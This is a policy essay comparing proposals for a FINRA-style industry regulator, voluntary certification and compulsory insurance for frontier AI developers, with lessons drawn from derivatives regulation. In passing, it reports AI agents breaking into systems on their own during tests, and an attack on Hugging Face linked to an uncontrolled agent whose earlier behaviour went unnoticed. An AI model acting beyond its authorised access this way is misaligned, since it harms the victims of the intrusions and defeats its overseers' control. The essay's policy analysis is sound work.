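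Within days, Bloomberg revealed a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to draw up. AI companies had complained that the government's recent interventions, such as the export controls on Fable 5, were improvised. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said it was unclear how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

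The plan met resistance in August. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected in a call with President Trump. He argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, preferred voluntary ratings like the film industry's. He said the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government intervention, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. Swap dealers adopted voluntary standards in the 1990s to avoid such intervention too.

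Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was choosing between these two models, both run by industry. Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The accord of 29 September did not create a self-regulatory organization (SRO). At its launch, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Bessent belongs to the task force that oversees the accord (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so he could revive his plan there. By early December the administration had not announced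 an SRO, and Hassabis's deadline was less than four weeks away.

### Thomas's design

The most detailed plan is in a second article, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026). Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the industry body. The supervising agency would update that threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Developers would also have to test models they use only internally, because a law on releases might not cover those models.

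Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Thomas thinks these limits on removal matter more since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. An industry body could therefore be harder for a president to control than a government agency.

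The supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline. If the body missed the deadline or wrote an inadequate rule, the supervisor could impose its own. Two existing agencies each have part of this power. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard but cannot punish a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises.

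Thomas would pay AI engineers market rates, about $1 million a year each, which is more than Congress allows for civil servants. A staff of 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that it would not depend on fees from a few developers. The charge would only partly remove that dependence, because some of those companies, including Google, also develop frontier models.

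### How much time it could save

Congress would have to pass a law to make an SRO's rules binding, so an SRO would not shorten the wait for legal authority, which has been the longest delay in the United States. It could save time afterwards because it could change its rules without another vote in Congress.

If researchers found that a standard test for biological risk misses a dangerous ability, an industry body using FINRA's procedure for minor changes could adopt a better test at once, and its supervisor could reverse the decision within 60 days. A larger change might take a few months, but at OpenAI's recent pace of releases it could still apply to the next model or the one after it. In California, by contrast, even a change to the AI law's definitions needs a vote in the legislature.

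Developers might also accept stricter rules if their rivals had to follow them too. Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in 2026, saying that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies that agree on safety measures among themselves risk breaking antitrust law, but Congress could exempt agreements they make through the SRO.

However, being able to write rules quickly does not give the body a reason to do so. Thomas concedes that, without pressure, its best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The supervisor's power to step in is supposed to prevent this, but the threat is weaker if the supervisor is slow. If the agency needs two years to write a rule, members can put off an unwelcome one for two years. A strict default rule, like those Congress once wrote for hazardous waste, would put more pressure on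 them.

FINRA's record is also a poor guide to how long an AI body would take to test a model, which is the most urgent part of the job, even if FINRA writes rules quickly. White House officials wanted the new body to test advanced models before their wider release, but FINRA plays almost no part in approving new investment products, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026).

Thomas suggests a temporary version that need not wait for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the resulting standards. A later president could drop the arrangement, as Trump did with the reporting duties Biden had imposed under the same act.

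### Who would control the body

The most common objection is that the companies would control their own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the way companies paid for ratings of their own securities before 2008. It also warns that a board's independent members can drift from the public's priorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA over conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2026).

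An independent majority gives only limited protection. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry members, the industry members need only two independent votes for a majority. Thomas would also require a majority of the industry members to approve each new independent member. This is meant to produce people the industry respects, but it would let developers keep out their sharpest critics. Letting the supervisor appoint some members directly would reduce this problem but give the president more influence over the board.

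An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with far more influence than a typical brokerage firm has over FINRA. Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. He also doubts that large developers would use the rules to keep out newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. But members could still choose tests that suited their own models, or rules that made it hard to release open-weight models.

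The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, a Washington Legal Foundation paper, that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts have not gone that far. According to the Cato Institute, they allow private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final authority. But in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

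Cato argues that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. A body that could block an AI model's release would need close government supervision, and the extra approvals and appeals would bring back the delays that a FINRA-style body was supposed to avoid. Cato prefers several specialised bodies, each attached to an existing agency. They would write standards and test models, but a federal agency would have to impose penalties and block models itself, or promptly review the bodies' decisions to do so.

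This objection is convincing for orders that stop a release but much weaker for technical standards, which a supervisor can approve in batches or reverse later. Thomas's own plan partly resembles Cato's, because the supervisor would handle most suspensions and large fines. An SRO would probably write tests faster than a government agency, but the agency would still need its own power to act in an emergency.

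### Certification that developers can choose

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary alternative in which the government would license private organisations to check whether developers meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifiers could compete, trying out different standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball also wants them to oversee each developer as a whole, including its internal models, because a rule that defines a "frontier model" soon goes out of date.

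Certifiers could change their standards quickly, but a developer would seek certification only if the legal protection was worth the cost. Suppose it costs $30 million a year and the developer sees a 4% annual chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit over misuse. The protection is worth about $20 million a year, so the developer stays out. If the chance rises to 10%, the protection is worth $50 million and the developer joins.

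This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. A company worth $200 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $800 billion. The protection would also not cover cases like the break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents acted on their own during tests and no customer misused them.

Certifiers competing for developers could also lower their standards. Ball includes safeguards against this. In the version Thomas describes, the government can withdraw a certifier's licence after one member's safety failure, which ends the protection of all its members. Thomas objects that a certifier with few members would put little pressure on each. A compulsory body avoids both problems because developers cannot stay out or look for an easier regulator. Ball's plan may be easier to pass, but it is likely to miss the developers that most need checking.

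### What the dealers' voluntary bodies lacked

In 1995, the Derivatives Policy Group could not make insurers join its dealers' agreement, and the SEC and CFTC had no power to rewrite its standards. The September 2026 accord has the same weaknesses, since any company can decline to sign and no agency can tighten its terms. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would fix both problems.

The supervisor needs its powers from the beginning. Under the securities law of 1934, stock exchanges largely governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" in the hope of never using it. According to Cato, this arrangement left gaps in regulation, but Congress did not greatly expand the SEC's powers over the exchanges until 1975. An AI law that gave the supervisor weak powers at first might take just as long to correct.

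Even a strong industry body cannot regulate what the law leaves out. The futures industry already had supervised self-regulation in the 1990s, but it did not cover private swaps because the CFTC had exempted them. Similarly, an AI body limited to released models could not regulate internal ones.

ISDA's margin model for uncleared swaps is a more encouraging precedent. The industry supplies the expertise, but regulators decide how much risk the margin must cover, so the industry cannot lower the standard. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, similarly concludes that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

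### Which agency would supervise it

In 1998 the CFTC's opponents questioned whether it had authority over swaps at all. An AI supervisor could face the same challenge if the president chose it without a new law. The SEC regulates securities, and a developer could argue that an AI model is not one. OpenAI and Anthropic are also private companies, although both were considering selling shares to the public in July. Congress could prevent this dispute by naming the agency and listing its powers, but it would first have to choose among several candidates:

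| Supervisor | Suggested by | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Bessent's plan | Long experience supervising SROs | Lacks the experts and security clearances to judge cyber and biological tests |
| Commerce Department | Google; Thomas in July | Already has an AI testing centre | Tends to promote industry |
| Treasury | Google | Helped develop the federal plan | Little technical expertise |
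| Energy Department | Google | Runs national laboratories | Little experience as a regulator |
| A new agency | Thomas in April | A fresh start | Hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to set up |
| Several existing agencies | Cato | Each knows its own field | Some risks fall between fields |

Technical staff matter because a supervisor that cannot judge a rule is unlikely to overrule the people who wrote it. The Commerce Department's testing centre is therefore the best starting point for such a supervisor. Thomas would turn the centre's testing and coordination staff into a new regulator within the department, separate from the part that only writes standards. The White House's reported influence over the centre is a drawback, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, moving the work to the SEC would not free it from that influence.

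Cato's plan for several supervisors would use agencies' existing expertise, but it could recreate the regulatory gaps of the swap market, where no single regulator had authority over every participant. The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity breach and a failure to control an AI agent. A body for cyber risks might examine the hacking methods without asking why OpenAI missed its agents' earlier behaviour. Specialised bodies could still run the tests, as long as one agency was responsible for supervising the developer as a whole.

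## Which derivatives tools depend on conditions that AI lacks

Supervisors of AI developers will want tools that work even when nobody has noticed a problem. Clearing and margin do this for derivatives by making firms set money aside in advance. But they depend on four conditions, almost none of which hold for the worst AI harms: losses are sums of money, market prices show every day how large the losses are, others can close or take over a failed firm's contracts, and a central bank can lend to sound firms that run short of cash.

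### Three AI harms compared with a failed swap

Regulators worry about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a developer can no longer stop its own model. A cyberattack is the most like a failed swap because the victim can add up its repair bills and lost sales, and someone else can pay that sum. Courts also put a figure on deaths, but money does not compensate for a death from a biological attack the way a margin payment covers a trading loss. Loss of control could range from an intrusion that engineers stop within days to mass deaths.

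None of these dangers has a market price. A developer's share price is a poor substitute because it reflects expected profits, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Mehta, who wants to adapt bank rules to AI, concedes that a developer has no counterparties who continually reprice its risk. Problems also take longer to detect. When a clearing member cannot meet a margin call, the problem is visible that day, whereas Anthropic took two to three months to detect its models' break-ins.

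A central bank can end a crisis caused by a shortage of cash. The Bank of England stopped the 2022 pension fund crisis by buying bonds, which worked because most of the funds were solvent. It could also lend to banks after a cyberattack on the payment system, but lending cannot contain a disease or regain control of a model. Mehta concludes that precautions matter more for AI because no equivalent remedy is available after something goes wrong.

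### Why AI harms do not net

Netting works because debts between the same parties cancel. An AI model's benefits and harms can fall on different parties. If a model saves hospitals $100 million and helps criminals steal $70 million from a bank, the hospitals' savings don't reduce the bank's loss.

Different developers' risks do not offset one another. One party's loss on a swap is the other's gain, but a trick that defeats one AI model's safeguards may also defeat a rival's. Developers also share cloud providers, training data and testing tools, any of which could make several models fail together.

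A default fund is also hard to copy. A clearing house sets members' contributions by estimating how far a failed member's contracts might fall in value before it sells them, but nobody can estimate the range of losses from an AI disaster in that way.

The nearest equivalent is insurance for American nuclear power, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) suggests as a model for AI. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The middle layer resembles a default fund because every operator helps pay for any operator's accident and so has a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout and colleagues propose that AI developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.

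Such a fund would be useful for medium-sized disasters. Split among six developers, $13 billion is about $2.2 billion each, which the largest could afford. But Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States. The two private layers of nuclear cover would pay about 0.1% of that.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, much as the holder of a futures contract can exit it. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because users had never received its weights.

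Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and run the model on their own computers. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Suppose someone discovers a year later that the model can help design a dangerous virus. The developer can take down its copy and release a safer version, and the government can order hosting companies to stop distributing the old one. None of these steps affects the copies people already have. Theft of the weights has the same result, except that the public may not know about it.

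Published model weights, like swaps made before a new rule, can persist after the rule takes effect. But weights don't expire as swaps do, and nobody has a list of who holds them, whereas the two parties to a swap are known.

A deposit against future harm cannot replace a careful decision before a model's weights are published. Publishing them lets outside researchers study the model in detail, and users need not worry that a company or government will suddenly cut them off, as happened with Fable 5. Some dangers also shrink with time, as when software companies repair the flaws that a model could exploit. A developer could offer the model only through its own servers at first, then publish the weights if months of use reveal no serious danger. This follows Collingridge's advice to prefer options that are easy to correct.

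### What compulsory insurance could cover

Liability insurance pays the victims when a court finds the policyholder responsible. Mandatory insurance for developers would resemble margin in one respect, because riskier developers would pay more before any harm occurred. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards.

Insurers can handle many losses if the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI agent's mistake. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, its annual payouts will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing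 in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

This is a realistic problem, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers advertised cover for a model's false statements or declining accuracy, but none offered to cover the combined losses if a widely shared model failed. The comparison relies on insurers' public materials, so it may overstate what they would pay.

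Investors could in principle take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price might also provide a market measure of AI risk, which is currently missing. But Leung and colleagues explain that no such market has formed because nobody has agreed on an event that should trigger the loss. A model can go offline for a day and cause little loss, or cause great damage while running normally.

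A harder limit is that the largest disasters could cost more than insurance would cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even the biggest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of cover.

| Harm | Could insurers price it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent makes a costly mistake for one company | Yes, and some already do | AI changes faster than claims data accumulates |
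| A cyberattack damages one company | Largely | Disputes over whether older policies cover AI |
| A model that thousands of companies use fails | Only up to a low cap | All the claims arrive together |
| An engineered disease causes a pandemic | Only a tiny share | Losses could reach trillions of dollars |
| AI causes human extinction | No | Nobody is left to pay or receive payment |

Trout would therefore make only the leading developers buy insurance, and only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount a year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Beyond about $500 million, Trout expects the market to fail, so the government would have to press developers to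 form a mutual insurer or force insurers to offer cover jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but is open about what insurers will not do voluntarily.

Insurance cover of $2 billion would be a small fraction of the losses in a pandemic. It would mainly help with prevention, if a specialised insurer inspected developers and paid for safety research. Trout argues that precautions against insurable disasters may also reduce the risk of worse ones. That is plausible if the same fault could cause both, though an insurer has little financial reason to study losses far above the most it would have to pay.

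Insurance also fails when nobody can make the responsible party pay. Someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model may be untraceable or have no money, and a court may not hold the developer responsible. Trout and colleagues cite a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to charge developers for near-misses, by letting courts award extra damages that reflect how much worse an incident could have been. If an incident had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the developer might owe $10 billion, which a large company can pay. But the court would have to estimate that probability, and nobody has a reliable method for doing so.

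### What posted capital could cover

A regulator could instead require developers to deposit money or prove that they hold enough to pay claims. This would protect the victims of a moderately costly cyberattack if a small developer went bankrupt. It would matter less for the largest companies. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb an unexpected $20 billion liability, while several start-ups could not. The judgement about start-ups may be out of date because their finances were changing quickly.

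Trout also argues that holding assets does little to correct a company's overconfidence, because no outsider has money at stake or a reason to check its work. A captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, has the same problem, so Trout would not let developers use one to meet the requirement.

Like the reserve that might have restrained AIG, a deposit would discourage risk only if it rose with the danger of a developer's models. A flat $5 billion deposit, for example, would cost a developer the same whether its next model was harmless or could help design a virus.

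### London in 1998 and China in 2026

The G20 leaders who agreed to reform derivatives in 2009 shared the aim of keeping the financial system stable. Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that digital regulation has no such shared aim because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Even with a shared aim, the G20 acted only after a crisis, and the last phase of the margin rules took effect 11 years after its leaders called for them.

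The United States and China have started with something much smaller. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American chip export controls out of the talks. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

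In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

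These positions leave room for warnings and shared testing methods, but not yet for common limits on what developers may build. A warning channel can work between rivals, since neither government wants an uncontrolled AI agent in its power grid. It is still unclear who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals how capable its models are or how poorly a developer protected them.

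The fear of China differs from the 1998 fear that swap dealers would move to London. Britain was an ally with its own financial regulators, and the United States stood to lose business. Matching rules in the two countries could remove the advantage of moving. The worry today is that China, a rival power, will gain a military and economic lead while American developers wait for permission. Matching rules would be harder to arrange with China because neither government can inspect the other's unreleased models, whereas a swaps regulator can at least compare two parties' reports of the same swap.

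Even so, the fear of China is a weak argument against compulsory insurance, because a premium of $30 million a year would barely affect a company that spends billions training a model.

Cooperation can also begin without China. Mehta thinks common minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from seeking the weakest rules. Paech suggests making access to a market conditional on following its rules, as the EU's AI Act already does.

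### The case for borrowing from finance

Several writers hold that finance's approach to systemic risk, the danger that one failure spreads through a whole system, does apply to AI. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Paech and Cohen find substantial parallels. In both fields, firms know more than their supervisors, and intervening late is harder because practices have become entrenched. Paech recommends reporting duties that reveal risks in advance, powers to act before harm occurs, and emergency plans. He contrasts the improvised response to Lehman Brothers' failure with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank's, for which officials had procedures ready.

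In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) draw on finance to identify four marks of systemic risk: large scale, harm to society beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections that let failures spread. They criticise the EU's AI Act for focusing on the most advanced models. A less advanced model could do more damage if many employers and lenders relied on it and it made the same biased decisions for all of them.

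Mehta's translation is the most literal. Besides the safety scores, it includes stricter rules for developers whose failure would affect the whole industry, public reports on safety, and regulators with their own technical staff. It also adapts "living wills", the plans that large banks write for their own failure. A developer would plan how to shut down a dangerous model, and the plan would reveal in advance which other systems depend on it.

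The case for applying derivatives tools to AI is persuasive for reporting, tracking connections between firms, and emergency planning, because none of these requires a market price or a limit on losses. However, INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that some would have to work much faster. Banks must be able to survive 30 days of severe stress, partly to give governments time to coordinate, while a serious AI crisis might require a response within a day.

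The case is weaker for Mehta's safety scores, the closest of these ideas to margin. A developer with a risky model would have to add testing and restrictions rather than post cash. This avoids putting a price on deaths, but a regulator still has to decide how much testing is enough. In finance, regulators can use data from past crises to set such requirements, but INSEAD Knowledge notes that AI has no comparable history. Mehta accepts that precise-looking scores could give false assurance and proposes to test them in pilot exercises first. Those exercises could show whether different evaluators give a model the same score, but not whether the required precautions would prevent a catastrophe.
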